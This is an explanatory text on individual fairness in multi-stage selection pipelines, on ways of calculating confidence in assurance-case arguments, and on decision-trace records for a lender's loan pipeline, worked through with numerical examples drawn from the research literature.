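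Sometimes the steps need different measures of similarity. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university admits. Two have their own funding, five need help with a quarter of the fees, and three need help with all of the fees. The financial aid office gives everyone the same chance of a full package, but only the students with their own funding can be sure of attending. If academic ability is the right measure for who gets to attend, the process is unfair even though both offices treated the ten students equally.

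### A limited number of places

When places are limited, one person's chances depend on who else has applied and in what order. Suppose an employer has one vacancy and three identical candidates. It considers them in turn until it fills the vacancy, accepting the first and second with probability 0.5 each and the third with certainty. The first candidate gets the job with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.25 each. This favours people who hear about the vacancy first, such as those with friends at the company.

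PermuteThenClassify removes the advantage of being considered early. The employer puts the candidates in random order and applies a fair classifier to each in turn, stopping when it has filled every place. If the number of candidates left equals the number of places left, the employer takes all of them.

Suppose the classifier accepts three candidates with probabilities 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and there is one place. Averaged over the six possible orders, their chances of getting it are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. The difference between any two candidates' chances is smaller than the difference between their acceptance probabilities. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no difference can grow, by pairing each order with the one in which the two people being compared swap positions. Within each pair, one person's chance of selection in the first order differs from the other person's chance in the second by at most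 the difference in their acceptance probabilities.

The selection can still be poor. If the classifier accepts 5% of candidates and the employer must select half of them, most of those selected will be whoever is at the end of the list. For such cases, Dwork and Ilvento propose WeightedSampling, which gives every possible group a weight equal to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities and picks one group with probability proportional to its weight. This can be very slow because there can be so many possible groups.

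Both methods need the full list of candidates. If an employer has to fill ten places, doesn't know how many people will apply and must answer each applicant immediately, no fair method exists. It has to accept the first ten in case nobody else applies, so the eleventh has no chance, however similar they are to the tenth. A lender with a fixed monthly budget could avoid this problem by collecting applications for a week and deciding them together.

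The order in which applications are reviewed can matter even when staff don't see who the applicants are. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank whose loan officers see only each applicant's risk band, but whose software sorts the applications by surname. If the budget runs out before the end of the list, people with surnames late in the alphabet lose their chance of a loan.

A quota can also make individual fairness impossible. Suppose a college has 200 places and needs at least half of its students to pay full fees. Of its applicants, 100 can pay and 500 can't, and ability is distributed equally in both groups. To fill its places, the college has to admit all 100 who can pay, which leaves 100 places for the other 500. Some of those 500 have at most a 20% chance of a place, while equally able applicants who can pay are certain of one. No selection method can fix this unless the quota or the number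 of places changes.

### Subgroups that the statistics miss

Group statistics can look better after a change that does not help the people who were losing out. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, an employer competes for advertising slots with a seller of household goods that bids especially high to show ads to new mothers.

Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of the women are new mothers. The employer tries to reach 30% of each group, but the seller outbids it for every new mother. The job advert therefore reaches 30 men and 18 women. To correct this, the employer bids more often for women and reaches half of the 60 who are not new mothers. An audit by sex would now find equal rates, with 30 men and 30 women reached, but the advert still reaches none of the new mothers.

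The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect any. The seller can legitimately target parents, so the distinction comes from outside the employer's own decisions. A test of individual fairness would detect the problem because an equally qualified mother and non-mother have very different chances of seeing the advert.

Group statistics can also wrongly suggest that a procedure treats similar individuals unfairly. In the example with acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, suppose the middle candidate is the only member of one group and the other two form a second group. Both groups have an average acceptance probability of 0.75. After PermuteThenClassify, the average is 0.31 for the first group and 0.34 for the second, even though the procedure has reduced the difference in probability between every pair of candidates.

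### Selecting a team and then scoring its members

The limits on how fast differences can grow no longer apply when a person's result depends on who else the company selected. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) compares two possible five-person teams, each with a bonus pool of 100. The bonus rule favours better-qualified members, but two teammates' shares never differ by more than their qualifications do, apart from rounding.

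Alice and Frank both have a qualification of 0.8. Alice's team includes another person at 0.8, so Alice gets a bonus of 35, while Frank is the best in a weaker team and gets 57. George, in Frank's team, has a qualification of 0.6 and gets 36, more than Bob, in Alice's team, who has 0.7 and gets 25. If the company tosses a coin to decide which team to hire, everyone has the same chance of a job and the bonuses are fair within each team, but the whole process is still unfair to Alice.

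A different bonus policy would reverse the unfairness. If all members of a team got the same bonus, based on the team's average qualification, Alice would get 60 and Frank 40.

A company can cause this kind of harm with good intentions. If it puts talented members of a minority on the same team for mutual support, they compete with each other for promotion. If it spreads them out so that each is the star of a weak team, they lose out under a policy of equal team bonuses. A malicious company could pair each one with a slightly better colleague from the majority, and an auditor who compared only average team quality would miss it.

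Testing the whole process would reveal these problems, but the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its bonus policy. Dwork and colleagues instead look for ways to select teams that stay fair under every policy in a stated set F. A selection method A is α-robust to F if, for every scoring rule f in F and every pair of people,

d(f∘A(u), f∘A(v)) ≤ α × D(u, v),

where f∘A(u) is the distribution of u's final result. With α = 1, this is the original limit, and a larger α is more lenient.

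They also give a condition that the company can check on the selection method itself. For each pair of people, the condition sorts the teams that either could join into clusters. Within a cluster, every permitted scoring rule must treat both people almost alike, whichever of the teams they are in. The selection method must then give both people almost the same chance of landing in each cluster. In both requirements, the allowed difference is proportional to D(u, v). The two people then have similar chances of getting similar scores, so their final results are similar.

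The coin toss between fixed teams fails this test if scores depend on teammates, because Alice joins Bob's team half the time and Frank never does.

One of their constructions, the Conditioning Mechanism, works for scoring rules under which replacing one team member with a similar person gives the newcomer a similar score. To select k people, the company:

1. gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, so that no two weights differ by more than the candidates' distance;
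2. includes each candidate in a provisional list with a probability equal to their weight, independently of the others;
3. picks k people at random from the list if it has at least k names, and otherwise starts again.

Because the draws are independent, similar candidates have similar chances of getting any given set of teammates. The company can later change its bonus policy without redesigning the selection, as long as the new policy still meets the condition on replacements. In an assurance case, this condition would be part of the interface contract between the hiring team and the managers who set bonuses. However, the mechanism can't guarantee a balanced team, such as three engineers and two designers.

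The company also has to decide whether to include people it didn't select when it compares candidates' chances. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of being hired and, if hired, one would have a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, a difference of 8 percentage points. If both are hired, the difference is 80 points. Dwork and colleagues define robustness for both comparisons. Under mild conditions, the Conditioning Mechanism meets the stricter definition, which applies only to people after selection. PermuteThenClassify is guaranteed to meet only the more lenient one.

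### Who counts as similar?

The main objection to individual fairness is that there is no agreed measure of similarity. Dwork and Ilvento call the need for such a measure the main practical barrier to using the definition, and assume that one exists. Dwork and colleagues describe the measure as society's best understanding of who is similar to whom, which leaves open who would specify it.

A lender could satisfy the definition with almost any rule by declaring all applicants very different from each other. If it measured similarity by its own risk score, the applicant whose £3,200 income the document reader recorded as £320 would look very different from someone whose £3,200 income was recorded correctly, and refusing only the first would seem fair.

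Group fairness also depends on disputed judgements, since equal opportunity requires someone to decide who is qualified, but individual fairness requires a judgement about every pair of people. Dwork and Ilvento point to research on learning fair rules from an "oracle" that can answer questions about similarity. This could reduce the number of judgements, but a person or institution would still have to act as the oracle.

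A lender can test a claim of individual fairness even if people agree on the distance between only some pairs of applications. Most people would accept that two applications that differ only in surname should have a distance of 0. The lender can send such pairs through the whole pipeline many times, and a clear difference in approval rates would refute the claim. Passing the test supports the claim only for pairs of that kind.

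The lender can also make a narrower claim, that its later steps never increase the differences between people's earlier scores. Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, take this approach to choosing k people from a list. If sᵢ is a candidate's score from an earlier classifier and pᵢ is the probability of selecting that candidate, they require

|pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

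for every pair. Whatever measure of similarity the scores respected, the selection respects it too, so the people who design the selection don't need to know the measure. The assurance case still needs a side-claim that the scores were fair to begin with, and this is where the disagreement about similarity remains.

### Selection that is both fair and useful

Picking k people at random would satisfy this requirement but ignore the scores. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore look for the fair selection with the highest expected total score. They raise or lower every score by the same amount until the results sum to k, while keeping each result between 0 and 1. These results are the selection probabilities.

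Suppose an employer wants two of four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores sum to 1.9, so the method adds 0.025 to each to get selection probabilities of 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925. The expected total score of the two people selected is about 1.32. A random choice would average 0.95, and always taking the top two would give 1.5, so in this example fairness reduces the expected total by about an eighth from the best possible.

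The method also improves on the earlier ones. When there are two places and three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, it always selects the candidate with a score of 1 and picks one of the others at random, for a total score of 1.5. PermuteThenClassify averages about 1.46 and WeightedSampling averages 1.375.

For candidates who arrive one at a time, Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by letting the employer keep some people on hold. If the employer has k places to fill and tolerates an extra difference of ε between any two people's chances, it needs to keep at most about 2k + 1/ε candidates on hold. With ten places and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is 120 people, however many apply. The guarantee on quality is much weaker, since the expected total score, out of a maximum of 10, could be up to 2.1 below the best fair result.

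These methods treat a group's value as the sum of its members' scores, so they don't suit a team whose members need complementary skills. They also control each person's chance of selection but not who is selected together. The procedure that turns the probabilities into a final list works on two candidates at a time, and if it compares two people whose probabilities sum to 1 or less, it never selects both. An employer that plans to score or promote people within the selected group therefore has to check the robustness condition of Dwork and colleagues.

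## Calculating confidence in the whole argument

An assessor who has reviewed the evidence for every step of a decision still has to judge how confident to be in the top-level claim. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate this from the assessor's confidence in the parts of the argument. The result depends heavily on how the parts relate to each other, and some formulas give figures that are far too high for a pipeline.

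### Confidence and reliability

An assessor might be 95% confident in the claim that the document reader's reliability is at least 98%. The remaining 5% is the assessor's probability that the claim is false, not the reader's failure rate. If the claim is false, the reader might misread 2.5% of incomes, or 10%. If clerks check another 2,000 applications and find few errors, the assessor's confidence may rise to 99%, although the reader works as before.

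An assessor can combine the two kinds of probability. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the pipeline refuses at most 5% of creditworthy applicants, and thinks it might refuse 20% if that claim is false. The assessor should then plan for a refusal rate of up to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

### Confidence in one piece of evidence

The most detailed recent method comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Before calculating anything, assessors must judge that the argument is logically sound and must deal with every defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim or a step. They then work upwards from the evidence. For each item,

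confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim.

In the lender's case, the measured claim is that clerks found 24 errors in 2,000 applications, and the useful claim is that the reader misreads at most 2% of incomes. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the sample is representative and would be 95% sure of the useful claim given the measured result and a representative sample. The assessor's confidence in the useful claim is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This figure is cautious because the reader might be accurate even if the sample was unrepresentative.

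A claim can have a high probability even when the evidence for it is weak, because the assessor may have believed it already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the clerks only glance at the payslips, they will report few errors whether or not the claim is true, so their report should barely change anyone's confidence in it.

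### Combining several subclaims

When a claim rests on several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby choose a formula according to how the subclaims support it:

- Diverse subclaims each support the whole claim in a different way, as when testing and automated analysis of the code both indicate that a program has no unreachable code.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate share of the possible problems, and the assessor weights them by the size of that share.
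- A contained subclaim adds nothing, because another subclaim already rules out every problem that it rules out.
- Cumulative subclaims build on each other, and the claim needs all of them.

The paper illustrates the formulas with three subclaims in which an assessor has confidence c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.8. The corresponding doubts, dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ, are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Formula | Calculation | Result | Assumption about dependence |
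|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 | None |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 | The subclaims are independent |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The second and third figures already allow for it |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | 0.85 | The subclaims cover separate problems |
| Partitioned, unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 | The same |
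| Contained | Largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.9 | One subclaim covers everything the others do |
| Diverse | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 | The doubts are independent |

(The original gives 0.865 for the unequal weights, but the sum is 0.86.) In the cumulative row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

The same three numbers thus give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. Most of that range comes from a question of logic: does the claim need all of the subclaims, or would any one of them be enough? Limits named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet show what follows in each case without any assumption about dependence. For n subclaims,

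max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ the smallest c

the largest c ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ).

In the example, the probability that all three subclaims are true is between 0.55 and 0.8, and the probability that at least one is true is between 0.9 and 1. The sum of doubts gives the lower limit of 0.55, and the formula for containment gives the lower limit of 0.9.

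The diverse formula should be used only with good evidence that the methods are independent. If an assessor has 95% confidence from testing and 90% from code analysis, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough, which lowers the result to just under 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, but a second favourable result should not make the assessor more doubtful. Even if the two methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95%, so the containment formula is a better fallback here than multiplying by the side-claim.

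### A pipeline in which every stage must work

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, all of which must work, and an assessor is 90% confident in each. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.7, multiplying the confidences gives 0.729, and averaging them gives 0.9.

Averaging the confidences in the three stages does not generally give the confidence that all three work. That confidence cannot be higher than the confidence in the least certain stage, but the average exceeds it unless all three confidences are equal. If they are equal, the average is correct only if the three claims are certain to be true together or false together. With confidences of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6, the average is 0.86, while the Fréchet limits put the answer between 0.58 and 0.6.

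The partition formula is correct when exactly one of several situations will arise. If the lender will buy its document reader from one supplier with probability 0.6 and from another with probability 0.4, and the assessor has 0.9 confidence in the first product and 0.8 in the second, then overall confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. The stages of a pipeline are not alternatives like these, because every application depends on all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless list the components of a larger system among the divisions that an assessor can treat as a partition.

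The partition formula can be made to work for components, but only by changing what the numbers mean. Suppose an assessor begins with no confidence in the pipeline and attributes a third of the possible problems to each stage. If evidence then rules out 90% of the problems in each third, the remaining doubt is 10% in total, so confidence in the pipeline is 0.9. But the doubt about any single stage is only a third of that 10%, so the assessor is about 97% confident in each stage, not 90%. With 97% for each stage, the sum of doubts also gives a confidence of 0.9. An assessor who is 90% confident in each stage, in the ordinary sense, and averages the figures will overstate confidence in the pipeline.

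For a pipeline, the cumulative formula is therefore the best choice if assessors can say how confident they would be in each stage assuming the earlier claims were true. If they can't, they should use the sum of doubts. The product has the same form as the series rule for reliability, but it requires the assessor's doubts about the stages to be independent, rather than the stages' failures. The reader and the risk score may fail on unrelated applications, but an assessor's doubts about them still rise and fall together because both claims rest on the same old sample of applicants.

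These formulas give low results for long arguments. The lender's case has five claims, each with a side-claim. If the assessor has 95% confidence in each of the ten, the sum of doubts gives 50% overall and the product gives about 60%. To reach 95% overall, the assessor would need about 99.5% confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended both formulas but now reserve them for special cases, partly because the results were always so low. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* raises a related objection, that every added claim lowers the result, so a more thorough case looks worse.

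The objection has some force if authors compete for a high confidence figure. But a hidden assumption is a reason for doubt even when nobody has written it down. An assessor who was 95% confident in the lender's claim before anyone mentioned weekly payslips should have been less confident.

The sum of doubts can still be too pessimistic, because a claim may be true even if one of its subclaims is false. If the reader misreads 2.2% of incomes but the rule wrongly refuses only 0.5% of the rest, wrongful refusals still total less than 5%. To account for such margins, the lender needs a model of the likely values at each stage, as McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend for combining uncertainties.

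### Taking a dangerous AI system offline

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the older formulas to the claim that if someone uses an advanced AI system for a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds.

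The paper calculates 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in the three subclaims from invented figures for the evidence and side-claims. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence in the whole argument. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 21.8%, or about 20% after including a side-claim that no time is lost between the steps. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit whether or not the subclaims are independent, although the paper describes it as assuming independence.

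Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact in this case. The later subclaims describe what happens once the earlier steps have succeeded, so Bloomfield and Rushby read the 81% as confidence in the update given detection, and the 56% as confidence in the shutdown given both detection and the update. Multiplying such figures gives the probability that all three subclaims are true, even if the subclaims are not independent.

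This is correct if the assessors meant their figures that way, but the wording of the subclaims can't guarantee that they did. The phrase "within five days of detection" specifies when the five days begin, not whether the assessor assumed the monitoring claim was true when choosing 81%. The paper warns that the three functions may share a team and a budget. If so, learning that monitoring works would be a reason to think better of the team and to raise the 81%. Assessors should therefore be asked directly: "Supposing that detection works, how confident are you in the update?"

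### When a Bayesian network is needed

Simple formulas are not enough when several subclaims depend on a common cause. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that has passed its tests. The result depends on whether the software is correct and on the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output is right. The software and the oracle are both based on the same specification, so if the specification is wrong, the software may be wrong and the oracle may accept it anyway.

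A Bayesian network, an influence diagram with only chance nodes, can represent how these probabilities depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. They give the software a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not. They also assume that a faulty specification nearly always leads to a faulty test oracle. In their example, correct software always passes its tests if the oracle is correct and passes half the time if it is faulty. Incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and much more often with a faulty one.

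With these inputs, incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time. (The published table gives incorrect software a 30% chance of passing with a bad oracle, but the published results follow only if that chance is about 86%.) A pass raises confidence in the software only from 98.5% to 99.5%. After a failed test, there is still a 59% chance that the software is correct and the oracle is at fault.

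The network also shows that testing only against specifications that reviewers have rated highly testable would help. Incorrect software would then pass 13% of the time, and a failed test would leave only a 36% chance that the software is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the inputs are invented, but the exercise draws attention to the oracle, which the original argument assumed was correct.

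A second calculation of confidence in the same argument doesn't use a network. It averages 99% for the specification, 97% for the tests and 92% for the oracle to get 96%. If the argument needs all three, confidence in it can't be above 92% and could be as low as 88%.

The lender's weekly payslips are a similar case. The specification for the document reader and the clerks' instructions for checking the reader both left out the pay period. An assessor who treated the quality of the reader and of the check as independent would have been too confident in both.

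Software cannot derive such a network from the assurance case alone. The argument doesn't record these dependencies, so a person has to identify them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple formulas by default and a network for steps with complicated dependencies. They suggest that trying to draw the network will show which steps those are.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability hides the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. Subjective logic keeps them apart by describing an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

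b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 in favour and 49 against, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the assessor starts from even odds, both opinions correspond to a probability of 50%, but more evidence could easily change the first and would hardly move the second.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to carry these opinions through a whole argument. The method uses one operation when a claim needs all of its subclaims, another when any one is enough, and a third, called fusion, when several sources support the same claim. Each link in the argument also has two opinions, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one on how far to believe it if the premise is false. An assessor can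 therefore express doubt about an inference separately from doubt about the evidence.

In their example, a top claim needs two subclaims, which rest on three items of evidence. They give each link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true, and complete disbelief when the premise is false. Doubt in the links limits belief in the top claim to 0.86, with 0.14 uncertainty, even if all the evidence is certain. If belief in the three items is instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. A reviewer can see that most of the shortfall in belief comes from missing knowledge and little from evidence against the claim.

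Dependent evidence is still a problem in subjective logic. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their main operations assume independent evidence and that real cases often violate this assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Suppose eight successful trials give an opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2). If two reports describe the same eight trials and an assessor fuses them as independent, the assessor gets the opinion for sixteen trials, (0.89, 0, 0.11), although the second report adds no evidence. Subjective logic has a separate operation for dependent sources, but the assessor has to know that the sources are dependent.

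The counting formulas also make it easy to confuse confidence with reliability. Entering the clerks' counts of 1,976 correct readings and 24 errors gives a belief of 0.987. This estimates how often the reader is right, not the probability that it misreads at most 2% of incomes.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The best-known critique of such calculations is by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory (an extension of probability that can leave some belief unassigned) or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. For nine methods, they found small changes to the inventors' own examples that produced implausible results. The other three had no worked example that the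 researchers could reproduce or sensibly modify.

One counterexample to the method by Ayoub and colleagues concerns a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the designers have eliminated twenty of them, and tests and analysis show that the last is rare enough. The method rates the sufficiency of the argument at 0.801. If someone entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, there is no good evidence about that hazard. But because the other twenty claims are well supported, the rating falls only to 0.765, and the argument still counts as acceptable.

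Graydon and Holloway then merge the first nineteen hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the rating falls to 0.079. This figure seems to be a mistake, since it is the sum of the three remaining values divided by 21. Dividing by three gives about 0.555. The rating still changes a lot for no good reason, but by less than they reported.

Their broader complaint was that the inventors offered little evidence, mostly a single example with a plausible answer. In the only experiment, 31 students assessed simple arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about one step on a verbal scale. The students' own repeated answers varied almost as much. The experiment was also a weak test because the researchers had used the same data to tune the method. Graydon and Holloway wanted proof that different assessors get similar results, that different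 but equally good arguments for the same system score alike, and that higher confidence goes with fewer accidents.

### Does the reply succeed?

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method avoids this problem because assessors apply it only to arguments they have already judged sound. Nobody would accept the claim about hazard 20 without evidence, so assessors would stop before calculating any confidence.

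This works for extreme cases. Their treatment of side-claims also handles another counterexample, in which confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.1% but confidence in safety fell only from 89% to 86%. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would bring confidence in safety close to zero.

The reply is less convincing for a subclaim that is weak but not hopeless. Suppose assessors accept all 21 claims as true, with 99% confidence in twenty and 70% in the other. The average is 97.6%, but confidence that the designers have dealt with every hazard can't exceed 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence helps identify such claims, which logical review would miss. An assessor could notice the 70% by reading the list, but not from the average alone.

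Bloomfield and Rushby also dismiss the objection that results depend on how an author divides the hazards. With confidences of 95% and 50% in two subclaims, the average is 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They reply that confidence in the smaller parts would be lower, just as a tenth of a test campaign is less convincing than the whole. But that example divides the evidence, and the objection is about dividing the claim. If a claim implies each of its parts, an assessor must be at least as confident in each part as in the whole, so the average would rise to at least 90.9%. The weighted formula solves this problem if the ten parts share the weight of the original claim, which keeps the result at 72.5%.

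The reply therefore prevents the method's most absurd results but does not correct the main fault the critics found, at least where assessors average subclaims that are all necessary. It also does not meet the demand for evidence, since Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial with real assessors.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, noted that methods based on Bayesian networks require an estimate of how likely a conclusion is when some of its premises are false. Experts can rarely provide this, and an estimate that is too high keeps confidence high after a crucial premise has failed. Nešić and colleagues leave those cases out and calculate only a lower limit on confidence, from the probability that the conclusion is true when all its premises are. On the examples on which the earlier methods had failed, confidence changed as they expected.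 This is still a test on examples, but a lower limit suits a chain of necessary steps much better than an average does.

### What the numbers are good for

Practitioners remain sceptical of quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* summarises interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view. Many also worry about the extra work. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that a typical case of about 350 elements would take 14 hours with a Bayesian network method, 26 hours with a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 hours with Certus, the authors' own method.

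These estimates come from a model, not from timing anyone. Diemert and Weber assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. They also assume that four out of five steps use default settings. The judgements about evidence account for most of the estimated time. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that a manager signed a document, but not to decide whether last year's applicants resemble this year's.

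Letting AI models supply the probabilities can save time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes replacing human experts with a panel of language models, mainly to make the estimates reproducible. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Another reason not to treat agreement among models as confirmation is that Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

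Rough numbers can help the lender compare options. Suppose an assessor has 1% doubt about the decision rule, 2% about the referral logs and 12% about whether the clerks' sample resembles current applications. Perfect evidence about the decision rule would remove one percentage point from the total doubt of 15%. A new sample that halved the 12% doubt would remove six points, and it would still remove more doubt than the evidence about the rule if each figure were wrong by a third.

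## Recording sub-decisions and updating the case while the system runs

An assurance case describes a pipeline at one moment, but the lender will continue to replace models, adjust thresholds and attract new kinds of applicants. To keep the case accurate, the lender needs records of what the pipeline did with each application. These records also help it explain a refusal or, after a default, find which step went wrong.

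### What a decision trace contains

A decision trace is a record of the inputs, versions, intermediate outputs and overrides from which someone can reconstruct a past decision. Many companies have only fragments of one, because the software that runs the models keeps one log, the rule engine keeps another, and the two may have no identifier in common. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered a whole decision. The paper proposes a new format, the Decision Event Schema, with one record per decision and six groups of fields. A record for the lender's decision rule might contain the following:

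| Group | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Inputs, with their sources and versions | Risk score of 31 from version 4.2 of the risk model; no fraud flag |
| Logic | The rules or model used, and the output | Rule 7 matched; approve |
| Boundary | Earlier decisions used, and the terms of each interface | Links to this applicant's risk score and fraud check |
| Quality | Confidence, and missing or old inputs | Latest bank statement is 40 days old |
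| Override | Whether a person changed the result, who and why | None |
| Time | Time, sequence number and a code that reveals later changes | 14:02 on 3 June, record 88,121 |

The boundary group is essential in a pipeline, but the schema makes it optional. None of the schema's ten mandatory fields is a link to an earlier decision, so a valid record can omit these links. The lender should make them mandatory.

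For each connection, the trace should identify the exact output the later step used, its units, and the version of the interface contract in force. An entry of "£800" for income looks normal, but "£800 a week" in a field for monthly income would expose the problem with weekly payslips. The trace should also distinguish an empty result from a missing one, because "no fraud flag" could mean that the fraud check found nothing or that it timed out.

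The lender needs to record human steps in the same detail, including what the reviewer saw, what they opened, and why they reached their verdict. It also needs records of people who dropped out or were removed by a filter. Barcelona Activa had no such records for the profiles its search left out.

A version number helps only if someone can look up how that version was made. Open Provenance demonstrates such a record for a loan pipeline. In it, a data engineer with the staff number 259 selected the loan file, split it, fitted the model and assessed its accuracy at 79.58%, and a manager approved the result. The demonstration presents the record as a way to keep track of responsibilities. The record also shows that the same person built and assessed the model, a weakness that the accuracy figure alone would not reveal.

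### A fraud score just below the threshold

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a transaction with a fraud score of 0.72. It passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, but it later turns out to be fraudulent. An ordinary log might show only that the transaction passed. To judge the decision, an investigator needs the score, the threshold at that time, the rules the software applied, and the reason for choosing that threshold.

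Companies are most likely to leave the reason out of the trace. Suppose the lender uses the same 0.75 threshold for loan applications. In its tests, 2% of applications with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 were fraudulent, and a manual review costs £30. On a £1,000 loan the expected loss is 2% × £1,000 = £20, which is less than the cost of a review, so the lender was right to let the application through even though it lost money on this one. On a £5,000 loan the expected loss is £100, so the threshold was too high. If the trace doesn't show that the lender chose 0.75 for small loans, an investigator can't tell whether the lender took a reasonable risk or applied the rule to the wrong product.

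Detailed records can slow down systems that make thousands of decisions a second, so Solozobov proposes three levels of detail. The shortest record takes an estimated 200 to 500 bytes and the fullest 5 to 20 kilobytes. One suggestion is to keep more detail for decisions that trigger an alert, but a score of 0.72 doesn't trigger one, so the missed frauds would be among the decisions with the least detailed records. Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision in a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, though that level still omits the links between decisions.

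A lender has little reason to save storage space, since a million applications a year, with five full records of 20 kilobytes each, would take up about 100 gigabytes. It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a borrower may default after two years, and a lender that kept the logs only for the legal minimum could no longer investigate. Data protection law, however, limits how much personal data a company may hold and for how long.

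### Accurate records of wrong inputs

For the applicant with the misread payslip, a complete trace would show an income of £320, a high risk score and a refusal under the correct rule. Every entry would accurately record what the pipeline did, but none would show that the applicant earned £3,200.

In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate their system's decision logic and trace format from one source file, so the trace can't describe different rules from the ones that ran. But they acknowledge that if a detector gives a low score of 0.05 to a real attempt to trick a language model, the result is "a clean trace leading to a wrong decision".

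Wrong inputs are especially hard to find when they make a case look safe. In another of Solozobov's examples, a fraudulent transaction would have scored 0.85 with current data but scores 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date. If the system wrongly flags a customer, a reviewer may look at the case or the customer may complain. Nobody reviews the transaction that scored 0.62, and its record looks like that of a legitimate transaction. Software that detects unusual patterns may not help either, since errors can leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged.

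The lender therefore needs a second source for the facts. It can keep the uploaded payslip as well as the extracted figure, and have clerks compare the two in a random sample that includes approved applications. The schema recommends storing personal data as hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. An investigator who has the original figure can check it against the hash, but one who has only the hash can't read the income from it, so the lender must also keep the originals, under tighter access.

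Hashes also protect the order and content of the log. If each record includes a hash of the one before, an old record that is changed will no longer match the hash in the next. This protection starts when the software writes the record, so it doesn't catch earlier errors, such as a misread income.

### How much of the record comes without extra work

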